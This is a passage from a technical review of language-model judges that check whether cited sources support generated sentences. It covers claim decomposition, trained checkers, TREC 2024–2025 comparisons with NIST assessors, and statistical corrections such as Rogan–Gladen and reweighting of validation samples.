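Division helped in seven of these eight cases. The smaller classifier gained 4.1 points on average, and the larger one gained 1.3. A T5-3B classifier trained only on WICE improved from 82.0 to 88.0. AUROC doesn't depend on a judge's threshold, so these gains can't come from strictness alone. The gains also suggest that division matters less for a model that can already handle complex sentences.

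*MiniCheck* later found little of this benefit with GPT-4, whose average rose by only 0.3 points when it judged subclaims. Of the seven trained checkers in the same comparison, four improved slightly and three got worse, with changes from −3.3 to +1.2 points. This test used Kamoi and colleagues' prompt for dividing claims but combined the results differently, so that a claim passed only if every subclaim passed.

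Accepting a claim only if every subclaim is accepted makes a judge stricter. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported subclaims and 20% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. It would accept a fully supported claim with three subclaims 86% of the time (0.95³), and a claim with one unsupported subclaim out of three 18% of the time (0.95² × 0.20). Splitting claims this way therefore tends to reduce false support but increase missed support, and the two effects can cancel out in an average.

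Faulty division is another possible cause. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) stresses that even perfect labels for badly divided subclaims can produce a wrong verdict. But such faults don't seem common enough to explain the small gains. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 text segments. Eleven had problems, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete division. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

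The evidence for each subclaim may matter more. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on rumours that spread on Twitter during news events. The model had to decide from news articles whether each rumour was true. In the conditions where the rumour was divided into subclaims, a single prompt contained the rumour, all its subclaims and the evidence. The table gives macro-F1.

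| Contents of the prompt | No subclaim labels | Correct subclaim labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim with all evidence | 56.4 | – |
| Subclaims, each followed by all the evidence | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Subclaims, each with its own evidence | 54.9 | 62.7 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that dividing a claim into subclaims helps when each subclaim comes with its own evidence and a reliable label. But giving the correct label for every subclaim in the prompt already reveals much of the answer, and without those labels, separate evidence produced the lowest score in the table. In practice, a judge has neither correct labels nor evidence that people have matched to each subclaim.

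They also tested the more realistic design, which repeats all the evidence for each subclaim and includes no labels, on two other datasets. Macro-F1 fell from 75.5 to 68.8 on MMM-Fact, which has several sources per claim, and from 73.7 to 72.5 on COVID-Fact, where the difference was not statistically significant. Repeating the evidence also makes the prompt much longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

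Better methods of dividing claims could still help. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) introduces an eight-billion-parameter model trained to divide claims for MiniCheck-7B. MiniCheck-7B's verdicts were better with this model than with other methods of division, averaging 71.4% balanced accuracy over six settings. Those comparisons show that the method of division matters, but not that dividing a claim is better than having a strong judge read it whole. A judge that explains before it labels can also go through the parts of a claim in a single call.

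### Models trained to reason

Small models may need training before written reasoning helps them. Rao and colleagues compared four versions of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on LLM-AggreFact, including their trained checker, ThinknCheck. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations in ThinknCheck's training data, and the researchers kept only those that led to the same label as the human annotation.

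| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, label only | 55.7 |
| Untrained, explanation first | 51.4 |
| Trained to give only a label | 57.5 |
| Trained to explain first (ThinknCheck) | 78.1 |

Asking the untrained model to reason made it worse, as with the weaker models in Ye and Durrett's experiment. The gap of 20.6 points between the two trained versions probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning. Label-only training barely improved on the untrained model, whereas MiniCheck-FT5, which is smaller and also gives no explanation, scores 74.7 on the benchmark. The label-only version also had a balanced accuracy of 21.7 on SciFact, far below the 50 it would get by always giving the same label. A failure in training or in reading its output seems a more likely cause of these low scores than an inability to judge without explanations.

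ThinknCheck was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. It tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the document when its reasoning was very short, and to reject supported claims when its reasoning was very long. This again links longer explanations to greater strictness, but Rao and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause, since harder claims also produce longer reasoning.

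Built-in reasoning seems to add little when large models judge ordinary claims. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 did about as well without it as o3 and GPT-5 did with it. But these models differ in much more than reasoning. A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, and ideally report false support and missed support separately.

Evidence on cost is also indirect. Developers generally charge for the tokens a model writes, so a long analysis before each label makes a judge slower and more expensive. Rao and colleagues did not train their checker on outputs from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, because its reasoning was too long-winded.

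## Judges and trained assessors on the same answers

Benchmarks reuse labels that annotators produced earlier, often for another purpose. At the TREC 2024 RAG track, by contrast, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o labelled the same newly written answers from dozens of competing systems. Researchers could then check whether GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on the label for each sentence and on the ranking of the systems.

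### The TREC 2024 comparison

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compare the two sets of labels in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. Their longer paper on the same study contains the prompt and the weighted scores described earlier.

Teams submitted 146 runs, each consisting of one system's answers to all the topics. The organisers had the resources to judge only the two highest-priority runs from each team in each task, 45 in total. The 36 topics came from recent Bing queries that call for a long answer, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. A system could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first, so that the budget would cover more topics.

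On 22 topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they labelled 4,165 pairs after seeing GPT-4o's label, which they could keep or change. Exact agreement with GPT-4o was 56% when they labelled from scratch and 72% when they saw its label first. Only the from-scratch labels are a proper test of the judge, because the assessors reached them independently.

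### Agreement on individual sentences

The table shows how the from-scratch labels compare, as percentages of all 6,742 pairs.

| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: no support** | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| **Total** | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

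The matching labels add up to 56.0%. Agreement by chance follows from the totals:

pₑ = (0.347 × 0.180) + (0.245 × 0.359) + (0.408 × 0.461) = 0.34

Cohen's kappa = (0.56 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.33

GPT-4o's agreement was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa treats all mismatches alike, but most of these were between neighbouring labels. Counting a one-step mismatch as half a disagreement raises kappa to 0.43. Thakur and colleagues describe the agreement as good, which seems generous. The study has no random sample that two NIST assessors both labelled, so the 0.33 can't be compared with agreement between humans.

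GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessor in 30.8% of pairs and a lower one in 13.2%. With half credit for partial support, the mean score is 0.64 by GPT-4o's labels (0.461 + 0.5 × 0.359) and 0.53 by the assessors' (0.408 + 0.5 × 0.245). Most of the gap comes from sentences for which the assessors found no support. GPT-4o agreed on only 39% of these, labelling 44% as partially supported and 17% as fully supported.

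*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which compares ways to grade search results automatically, notes that other models also often assign higher grades than people.

### Why the rankings still agree

The judge and the assessors agreed much more closely when the 2024 study ranked whole runs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall.

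Averaging explains most of the contrast. Each run has about 150 judged sentences, so random errors in single labels largely cancel out. GPT-4o also scored every run higher than the assessors did. Averaging doesn't remove that bias, but the bias changes the order of the runs only if it is stronger for some than for others. The runs' precision ranged widely, from about 0.1 to 0.79 by the assessors' labels, so moderate errors rarely reversed the order of two runs. For single answers, which have only a few sentences each, tau was 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall.

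GPT-4o gave the run webis-manual a precision of 0.70, while the assessors gave it about 0.1. The human results list 1.7 sentences per answer for this run and GPT-4o's list 14.1, so the low score probably includes zeros for answers that nobody assessed. Recalculating tau from the published run scores gives the reported 0.884 only if webis-manual is left out, and 0.84 if it is included.

A few very weak systems can inflate tau, since any judge can tell them from good ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, raised this objection to a parallel study from TREC 2024, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). That study concerned relevance, meaning whether a retrieved passage helps answer the query. Its tau was 0.89 for 75 systems but fell to 0.84 when Clarke and Dietz removed the 15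 weakest. They also found a system that scored 0.81 by the model's labels but 0.63 by the assessors'. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites another relevance experiment in which tau dropped to about 0.51 for the 20 best systems.

The support scores show a milder version of the same problem. Among the 20 runs that the assessors rated highest for precision, tau is 0.74. GPT-4o reversed 13% of the pairs of runs within this group, but only 4% of the other pairs. Developers usually want to compare their system with others of similar quality, and the judge is least dependable for those comparisons.

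For example, the assessors gave two runs from one team, neurag and neuragfix, precisions of 0.644 and 0.569, while GPT-4o gave them 0.735 and 0.737. On the other 14 topics, the assessors again put neurag ahead, by 7 points, and GPT-4o put neuragfix slightly ahead. A team that relied on GPT-4o would have seen no reason to prefer neurag. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* suggests a minimum tau of 0.9 for replacing human labels, though any such threshold is partly a matter of convention. GPT-4o's tau fell just short of 0.9 even for the whole field.

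### Correcting an observed support rate

A judge that makes errors can still give a usable estimate of how often a system's citations support its sentences, if its error rates are known. The simplest version of this estimate requires two labels, so partial support counts as a failure here.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: not full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 30.4 | 10.4 | 40.8 |
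| **Assessor: not full** | 15.7 | 43.5 | 59.2 |

*Sensitivity* (q₁) is the share of fully supported sentences that the judge accepts, here 30.4 ÷ 40.8 = 0.745. *Specificity* (q₀) is the share of the remaining sentences that it rejects, here 43.5 ÷ 59.2 = 0.735. GPT-4o thus wrongly rejected about one in four fully supported sentences (missed support) and wrongly accepted about one in four of the others (false support).

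Let θ be the support rate that assessors would find and p the rate that the judge reports. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the supported sentences and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the rest, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges, with a confidence interval.

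Suppose GPT-4o finds full support for 60% of a new system's sentences. The corrected rate is

(0.60 + 0.735 − 1) ÷ (0.735 + 0.745 − 1) = 0.335 ÷ 0.480 = 0.70

The correction raises the rate, even though GPT-4o overestimated support overall in the TREC data. As in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the judge overestimates the share of supported sentences when the true share is low and underestimates it when the true share is high. Here, the errors cancel out when about 51% of sentences are supported.

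Correction also magnifies uncertainty. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.48 here, so each point of difference in the judge's figures becomes about two points after correction. A standard approximation for the variance of the corrected rate is

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(p) + (1 − θ)² Var(q₀) + θ² Var(q₁)] ÷ J²

If the 60% is measured on 1,000 sentences, and the two error rates on 100 supported and 100 unsupported sentences that people have labelled, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 55% to 85%. The uncorrected 60% would have a narrower interval, 57% to 63%, which excludes the corrected estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. At J = 0, the judge accepts supported and unsupported sentences equally often, so no correction is possible.

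The formula treats the human labels as the truth. It estimates what NIST's assessors would have reported, including their mistakes.

### When error rates differ between systems

Applying the TREC error rates to a new system assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on that system's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this assumption judge invariance. The assumption can fail even if the judge treats every system exactly the same way.

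The reason is that "not fully supported" covers two kinds of sentence. GPT-4o accepted 40% of the sentences that assessors had labelled as partially supported, but only 17% of those with no support. Suppose two systems each have full support for half their sentences. The remaining sentences all have partial support in the first system and no support in the second. GPT-4o would report support rates of about 57% and 46%. The correction, which uses an average specificity of 0.735, would change these to 64% and 40%. The systems have the same rate of full support, but their corrected rates would be 24 points apart, about twice the gap before the correction.

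A judge might also favour text from its own model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested this by planting contradictions in the sources given to models that wrote answers, then having three judges check the answers against the original sources. When an answer had avoided the planted false claim, the judge that shared a model with the writer flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two did (confidence interval 2.0 to 6.6). Since every judge saw the same answers, differences in quality between the writers can't explain this gap.

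The TREC 2024 scores show no clear sign of such favouritism. Two pairs of runs appear, from their names, to differ only in the model that wrote the answers.

| Precision, from-scratch topics | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| listgalore, written by GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.699 |
| listgalore, written by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| baseline_frag, written by GPT-4o | 0.654 | 0.741 |
| baseline_frag, written by Command R+ | 0.642 | 0.778 |

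In both pairs, the assessors rated the GPT-4o answers slightly higher and the GPT-4o judge rated them lower. Two pairs are too few to rule out a bias of a few points.

A safer method is to have people label a sample of each system's own sentences. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator of this kind, PPI++:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other sentences − judge's rate in the sample)

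Suppose people find support for 55% of the sampled sentences and the judge finds support for 62% of them. The judge finds support for 60% of the system's other sentences. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.55 + (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.53. λ should be smaller when the judge is weaker, and with λ = 0 the estimate is the human rate. With this method, the judge only makes the estimate more precise, but every new system needs its own human labels.

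### Labels made after seeing the judge's

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement was 16 points higher and kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.57. An obvious explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has just seen. Seeing the label could also improve the assessors' work, for instance by prompting them to reread a passage they had read too quickly. Both effects would raise agreement, but only the second would make the assessors' labels better.

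The table gives the share of GPT-4o's labels that the assessors shared.

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agrees, from scratch | Assessor agrees, label shown |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 84% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| Full support | 66% | 76% |

The largest rise is for partial support, where the boundaries are vaguest and a suggested label can most easily influence the assessor. Assessors still overruled GPT-4o on clear mistakes. GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose no support for 5.9% of pairs when assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's label, and for 6.3% when they saw it.

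The comparison can't measure anchoring, because the two conditions used different topics, and the 14 topics may have been easier. GPT-4o's labels give little sign of this, since it found full support for 46% of pairs in one set and 49% in the other, but sets with similar percentages can still differ in difficulty. A proper test would assign the same pairs at random to assessors who see the label and assessors who don't. Some of the labels shown could also be deliberately wrong, to measure how often assessors accept them.

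The organisers of TREC Auto-Judge, a newer track that compares judges, plan to have assessors and models work together in a later year. Their proposal lists the challenge of giving assessors context without priming them to agree.

Anchored labels are a poor basis for correcting a judge. The post-edited labels would give GPT-4o a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.79, and correcting with those values would leave the 60% in the earlier example unchanged instead of raising it to 70%. If the assessors merely followed the judge, their labels would repeat its errors and could not be used to detect them.

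Agreement on sentences was higher in this condition, but agreement on run rankings was lower, with a tau of 0.79 for precision and 0.82 for recall. This is probably because there were fewer topics, which left only about 93 judged sentences per run. For single answers, tau was higher than in the from-scratch condition, at 0.61 and 0.67.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

So far, every disagreement has counted as the judge's error. To test whether this is fair, Thakur and colleagues randomly selected 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 pairs in all, and had another person label them from scratch.

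| Independent judge's label matches | From-scratch topics | Post-edited topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| NIST assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

When GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. This held even on the post-edited topics, where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it. Many of the disagreements that the confusion matrix counts as GPT-4o's errors may therefore be the assessors' errors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* treats rankings based on NIST's labels as the gold standard, so no judge can score higher than the assessors under that convention.

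The result still depends on one person's standard, which seems to have been lenient. Across the 537 pairs, the independent judge found full support in 50%, while the assessors had found no support in 47%. A lenient judge would tend to side with GPT-4o, because it had usually given the higher label. Someone who marked every from-scratch disagreement as fully supported, without reading anything, would match GPT-4o in about 36% of cases and the assessor in 24%. The independent judge matched GPT-4o in 51%, well above that 36%, so leniency is unlikely to fully explain the result.

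A sample of disagreements can show which side a third person tends to take, but it can't show how accurate either side is. It excludes every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor agree, and they may both be wrong on some of those. Disagreements make up 44% of the from-scratch pairs. If the sample is representative of them, the independent judge would agree with GPT-4o on 22% of all from-scratch pairs and with the assessor on 14%. How the judge would label the other 56%, on which GPT-4o and the assessor agree, is unknown.

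| Share of the shared labels that the independent judge accepts | Overall agreement with GPT-4o | Overall agreement with the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 70% |
| 80% | 67% | 58% |
| 60% | 56% | 47% |

GPT-4o leads by about 9 points in every row, but its overall agreement could be high or mediocre. A random sample that included agreements would have shown which.

The kappas from this sample also can't be compared with the 0.33 for all pairs. On the from-scratch topics, Thakur and colleagues report a kappa of 0.29 between the independent judge and GPT-4o, and −0.03 between the independent judge and the assessor. The sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so any label that matches GPT-4o's must differ from the assessor's, and a higher kappa with one tends to mean a lower kappa with the other.

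Thakur and colleagues gave the same pairs to Llama 3.1 405B with the same prompt. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch topics and 0.46 on the others, while its kappa with the assessors was negative on both. They count this in favour of language model judges, but it is weak support because GPT-4o and Llama each labelled about half the pairs as partially supported, which neither the assessors nor the independent judge did. Two models with the same bias under the same prompt will agree even on labels that are wrong. A panel of such models would therefore look reliable by its internal agreement and still have that bias.

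### TREC 2025

In 2025, the RAG track switched from short queries to requests of several sentences, and from GPT-4o to GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. Upadhyay and colleagues report support scores from GPT-OSS 120B and from NIST's assessors on 17 topics.

Labels from the new judge, GPT-OSS 120B, also produced higher scores than the assessors' labels, with weighted recall averaging about 0.55 against 0.42 over 55 runs. The published scores give a tau of about 0.84 between the two rankings of runs by recall, and about 0.72 for the 20 runs that the assessors rated highest, which is slightly weaker agreement with the assessors than GPT-4o had. Because the topics, the systems and the judge all changed between the two years, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-OSS 120B is a better or worse judge than GPT-4o.

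Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation at the level of whole runs, but it could be far off for particular runs. The assessors gave two runs almost the same precision, 0.495 and 0.487, while GPT-OSS 120B gave them 0.804 and 0.567. With 17 topics, chance could explain a gap of a few points but hardly one of 24. Correcting both scores with one pair of error rates would not close the gap, so this is the clearest case in the TREC data against assuming the same error rates for every run.

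RAGTIME, the multilingual track, needed 25,032 support labels, but because of an error in distributing the work, the assessors produced only 17,071. GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961, almost a third. Lawrie and colleagues checked it on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that assessors had already labelled, where it reached a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. If half the sample was labelled as supported and both figures refer to that label, its specificity was about 0.82 and its kappa about 0.63.

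That is well above GPT-4o's kappa of 0.47 with two labels in 2024, though the documents, languages and sampling differ. Lawrie and colleagues wanted better accuracy, but they found a similar level of agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' labels themselves, and they conclude that the human labels also need more investigation. A model judge can't be expected to agree with assessors much more closely than other careful people do.

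### Systems that adapt to the judge

Most of the systems in these comparisons were not built to score well with the judge. Once developers know how a judge works, they can run a similar check inside their own system and delete any citation that fails it. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) tried this at TREC 2025. In RAGTIME's automatic evaluation, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where assessors labelled the citations by hand, precision for variants of the approach ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

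The automatic score had stopped distinguishing systems that people could still tell apart. This is a more serious objection to replacing assessors than an imperfect tau, because a judge that ranked last year's systems well may still fail on systems designed with that judge in mind.

TREC Auto-Judge began as a way to study such problems on new systems. Its benchmark, described in *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), collects answers from three TREC 2025 tracks and compares judges with the official results. It measures agreement on both labels and rankings, and the organisers delay releasing the human labels so that models can't learn them in training.

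Farzi and colleagues' first result for citation support measures agreement between two automatic judges, not agreement with people. A judge based on Llama 3.1 70B reached a tau of only 0.465 with RAGTIME's official sentence-support scores, which came from Auto-ARGUE, an automatic evaluator that ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Farzi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different Llama versions and a different way of combining labels. If they are right, two closely related judges with the same prompt for checking citations can produce quite different rankings. The Pearson correlation between their scores was 0.80, which suggests that the judges separated strong systems from weak ones but ordered similar systems differently.

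A later competition, Rag4Reports, did use a human ranking as its reference. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues describe nine judges, most of them student projects, that ranked RAGTIME systems by the overall quality of their reports. Their best entry used an entailment classifier, not a prompted model, to decide whether the first document cited for each passage of a report supported that passage. Its tau of 0.56 was the highest of any submitted judge, though the organisers' own Auto-ARGUE reached 0.64. A prompted judge that scored reports against a checklist reached 0.30, and ranking reports by length gave 0.22.

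The checklist judge never looked at the citations, so this result doesn't show that classifiers check citations better than prompted models. The official ranking gave citations a lot of weight, which gave an advantage to any judge that checked them, whatever model it used. Even the best automatic rankings of these newer systems fell well short of the 0.88 to 0.89 from TREC 2024, although that earlier figure covered only support.

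In a larger test now under way, teams had until October 14, 2026 to submit judges for answers from two TREC 2026 tracks, according to the schedule of TREC Auto-Judge (2025). The organisers will score the judges against manual assessments that become available after the TREC 2026 conference.

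## Small human checks in studies that rely on a judge

TREC studied the judge itself, but most papers use a judge to measure something else, such as how often a search engine's citations support its claims, because they have far too many claims to label by hand. The judge labels every claim, and a few people label a small sample to show that the judge is reliable. Agreement in these samples is usually much higher than the kappa of 0.33 between GPT-4o and NIST's assessors at TREC.

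### Recent validation samples

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a verbatim quote to each claim. A judge decided whether the quotes supported every point of the claim. One answer recommends counselling a patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote covers the aspirin and the dose but not when to start it, so the claim is partially supported.

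Two other studies audit search products. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and compared each citing passage with the page it cited. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos, mainly against the videos' transcripts. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used a judge to compare claims from a sample of them with Wikipedia and other vetted websites.

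| | Judge | Labels | Sample | Sampling by judge's verdict | Annotators saw verdict | Agreement between humans | Judge's agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Three | 70 | 30 full, 30 partial, 10 neither | No | Kappa 0.85 | Kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | Five | 200 | 100 supported, 40 fabricated, 60 in between | Not stated | Alpha 0.81 | Kappa 0.86 |
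| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash | Two | 102 and 101 | Half supported, half not | Not stated | 88% on 49 claims | 90% and 95% |
| | GPT-5.2 | Two | Same | By Gemini's verdict | Not stated | Same | 82% and 94% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | Two | Same | By Gemini's verdict | Not stated | Same | 80% and 90% |
| Saeed and Razniewski | GPT-4.1 nano | Three | 99 and 30 | Equal numbers of each | Yes | One annotator | 88% and 84% |

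*Verified Misguidance* reports a kappa range of 0.79 to 0.88 in its main text (0.80 to 0.86 in its appendix) for five classification tasks. Only one of these tasks concerns support, and the table shows its kappa. The other four classify queries by intent, and web pages by purpose, subject and type of publisher.

The figures in *LLMpedia* are not fully consistent. The annotator confirmed 82% of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, which is 27 claims, yet the paper reports that the annotator labeled only 24 claims as refuted. For the smaller sample, it reports 93.3% agreement on ten "supported" verdicts, which is impossible with one annotator.

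Specialist claims may need specialist annotators. SourceCheckup (2025), an audit of the web sources that models cite for medical questions, compared a GPT-4o pipeline with doctors. In law, even experts may disagree about what a source supports. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, evaluate Chinese legal research reports by checking three properties of each citation:

- *Existence*: the cited law or case can be found.
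- *Fidelity*: the report describes it faithfully, including its conditions and exceptions.
- *Applicability*: it supports the particular claim to which it is attached.

Applicability is the closest of the three to support, because a report can describe a rule accurately and still use it to back a stronger claim than the rule allows.

*LegalCiteTrust* had people audit the labels, ran the judge repeatedly and resampled the results. It cautions that these checks test consistency with its protocol, not agreement with objective legal truth. Repeating the judge shows whether it gives the same answer twice, and resampling shows how far the averages depend on the choice of items, but neither would expose a judge that is always too lenient.

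### Why agreement is higher than at TREC

Newer models may explain part of this, but not all of it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o from the same year, had a kappa of 0.86 in *Verified Misguidance*.

In *LLMpedia*, the annotator saw each verdict and either accepted it or chose another label, which may have raised agreement. At TREC, exact agreement was 16 points higher when assessors saw GPT-4o's label first. But Zhang and colleagues hid the verdicts from their annotators and still got a kappa above 0.8.

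Sampling equal numbers of each verdict can raise kappa sharply when one label is rare, because it lowers the agreement expected by chance. But it would have made little difference with TREC's three labels. Drawing equal numbers of GPT-4o's verdicts would have raised kappa from 0.33 to about 0.38, and the 30:30:10 split that Zhang and colleagues used would have lowered it to about 0.30.

The items probably matter more. In the clinical study, the judge read one or two quotes per claim, averaging roughly 110 to 200 characters each, depending on the model. TREC passages usually had 500 to 1,000 characters. The answering model had also picked each quote to match its claim, so the judge rarely had to decide whether the evidence was relevant and mainly had to notice whether a detail was missing. It found no support, or a contradiction, for fewer than 2% of the 7,049 claims with a valid quote.

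The web pages in *Verified Misguidance* are much longer. But 140 of the 200 sampled citations had one of the two extreme labels, "supported" or "fabricated", which are probably easier to agree on than the three in between. Each reference label was also the majority vote of three annotators, which removes some annotator mistakes. The judge's average kappa with individual annotators was slightly lower, at 0.84.

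Clear definitions help too, especially when the annotators know them well. The two annotators in the clinical study co-wrote the paper, and the judge agreed with each of them about as closely as they agreed with each other. At TREC, the assessors and GPT-4o had slightly different definitions of partial support.

Two studies can both report high agreement but measure it on different questions. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* assesses the main claim of a passage and treats incidental details as secondary. Under that rule, the missing starting date for aspirin would probably make the claim "amplified" at worst, which the paper does not count as a failure. In the video audit, a specific detail missing from the evidence makes a claim "unverifiable", and therefore unsupported.

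### Reweighting a sample drawn by verdict

All four studies in the table chose their samples by the judge's verdict. This guarantees enough examples of rare verdicts, but it distorts some of the error rates.

The second annotator in the video audit labelled 101 claims. The published figures imply the following results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Annotator: supported | Annotator: not supported | Total |
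|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini: supported** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Gemini: not supported** | 5 | 46 | 51 |

Gemini was right about all 50 claims it accepted and 46 of the 51 it rejected (90%). These are fair estimates of how often each verdict is right. Sampling more claims with one verdict would make the estimate for that verdict more precise without biasing it.

Error rates calculated from the columns are misleading because half of the sample consists of claims that Gemini rejected, whereas it rejected only about 558 of the 11,943 claims in the full set (4.7%). For example, Gemini rejected 5 of the 55 sampled claims that the annotator considered supported, but this 9% overstates its missed-support rate in the full set. Each rejected claim in the sample represents about 11 claims, and each accepted one about 228. Multiplying the counts in each row by these weights gives estimates for the full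 set.

| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini: supported** | 11,385 | 0 | 11,385 |
| **Gemini: not supported** | 55 | 503 | 558 |

The estimated rate of missed support is now 55 ÷ 11,440, or 0.5%.

For each verdict, let *w* be the share of the full set that received it, and *a* the share of sampled items with that verdict that people consider supported. The support rate by human standards is the sum of *w* × *a* over all verdicts. Missed support is the share of this sum that comes from verdicts other than "supported". The Rogan–Gladen correction is unnecessary here because the sample comes from the same set of claims and the verdict shares are known.

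The sample is also too small to measure false support precisely. Gemini made no such errors on the 50 accepted claims that were checked. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which is 6% here. Reweighting that rate to all the claims Gemini accepted gives about 683 unsupported claims, more than the 503 it caught. Gemini may therefore have caught anywhere from 42% to all of the unsupported claims.

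A single error among those 50 claims would have lowered agreement in the sample only from 95% to 94%, but after reweighting, it would have lowered the estimated share of unsupported claims that Gemini caught from 100% to 69%. Gemini also disagreed with the first annotator on 10 of 102 claims. The paper doesn't report how many of these were false support, but each one that was would represent more than 200 claims.

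The sample is even less informative about GPT-5.2, which rejected 12% to 19% of claims, depending on the subject area. Gemini accepted most of the claims that GPT-5.2 rejected. These disputed claims largely determine whether the system's failure rate is nearer 5% or 15%, but a random sample of 50 claims accepted by Gemini might contain only four to seven of them.

Reweighting the sample in *LLMpedia* to match the full evaluation changes the main result. Saeed and Razniewski argue that disagreements between the annotator and the judge largely cancel out, because the annotator counted 37 supported claims in the larger sample and the judge counted 33. But that comparison holds only for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict.

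| Judge's verdict | Share of claims | Verdicts the annotator confirmed | Supported claims, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 68.4% | 29 of 33 | 60.1% |
| Refuted | 1.2% | 27 of 33 | 0 to 0.2% |
| Insufficient evidence | 30.5% | 31 of 33 | 0 to 1.8% |

The last column gives ranges because the paper doesn't show which label the annotator chose when rejecting a verdict. The corrected share of supported claims is between 60% and 62%, compared with the published 68.4%. This correction is approximate because the published shares are averages over articles. It also relies on a check of only 33 "supported" verdicts, so the true share of "supported" verdicts that are correct could be anywhere from about 73% to 95%.

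In the clinical study, the judge was too strict by the annotators' standard. Both annotators accepted all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, and whenever they disagreed with the judge, they gave the higher label. Of the 30 "partially supported" claims, one annotator upgraded four to full support and the other upgraded five. One of them also upgraded a claim from the lowest group. After reweighting, 61% to 63% of the claims with valid quotes count as fully supported under the annotators' labels, compared with 55% under the judge's.

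This correction affects some models much more than others. Claude Opus 5, which had many partial verdicts, would rise from 38% to between 46% and 48%, while GPT-5.4 would rise only from 77% to about 80%. These figures assume that the judge is equally strict with every model. The sample is too small to test that assumption, because 70 pairs from 14 models average only five per model.

### Disagreement without a reading error

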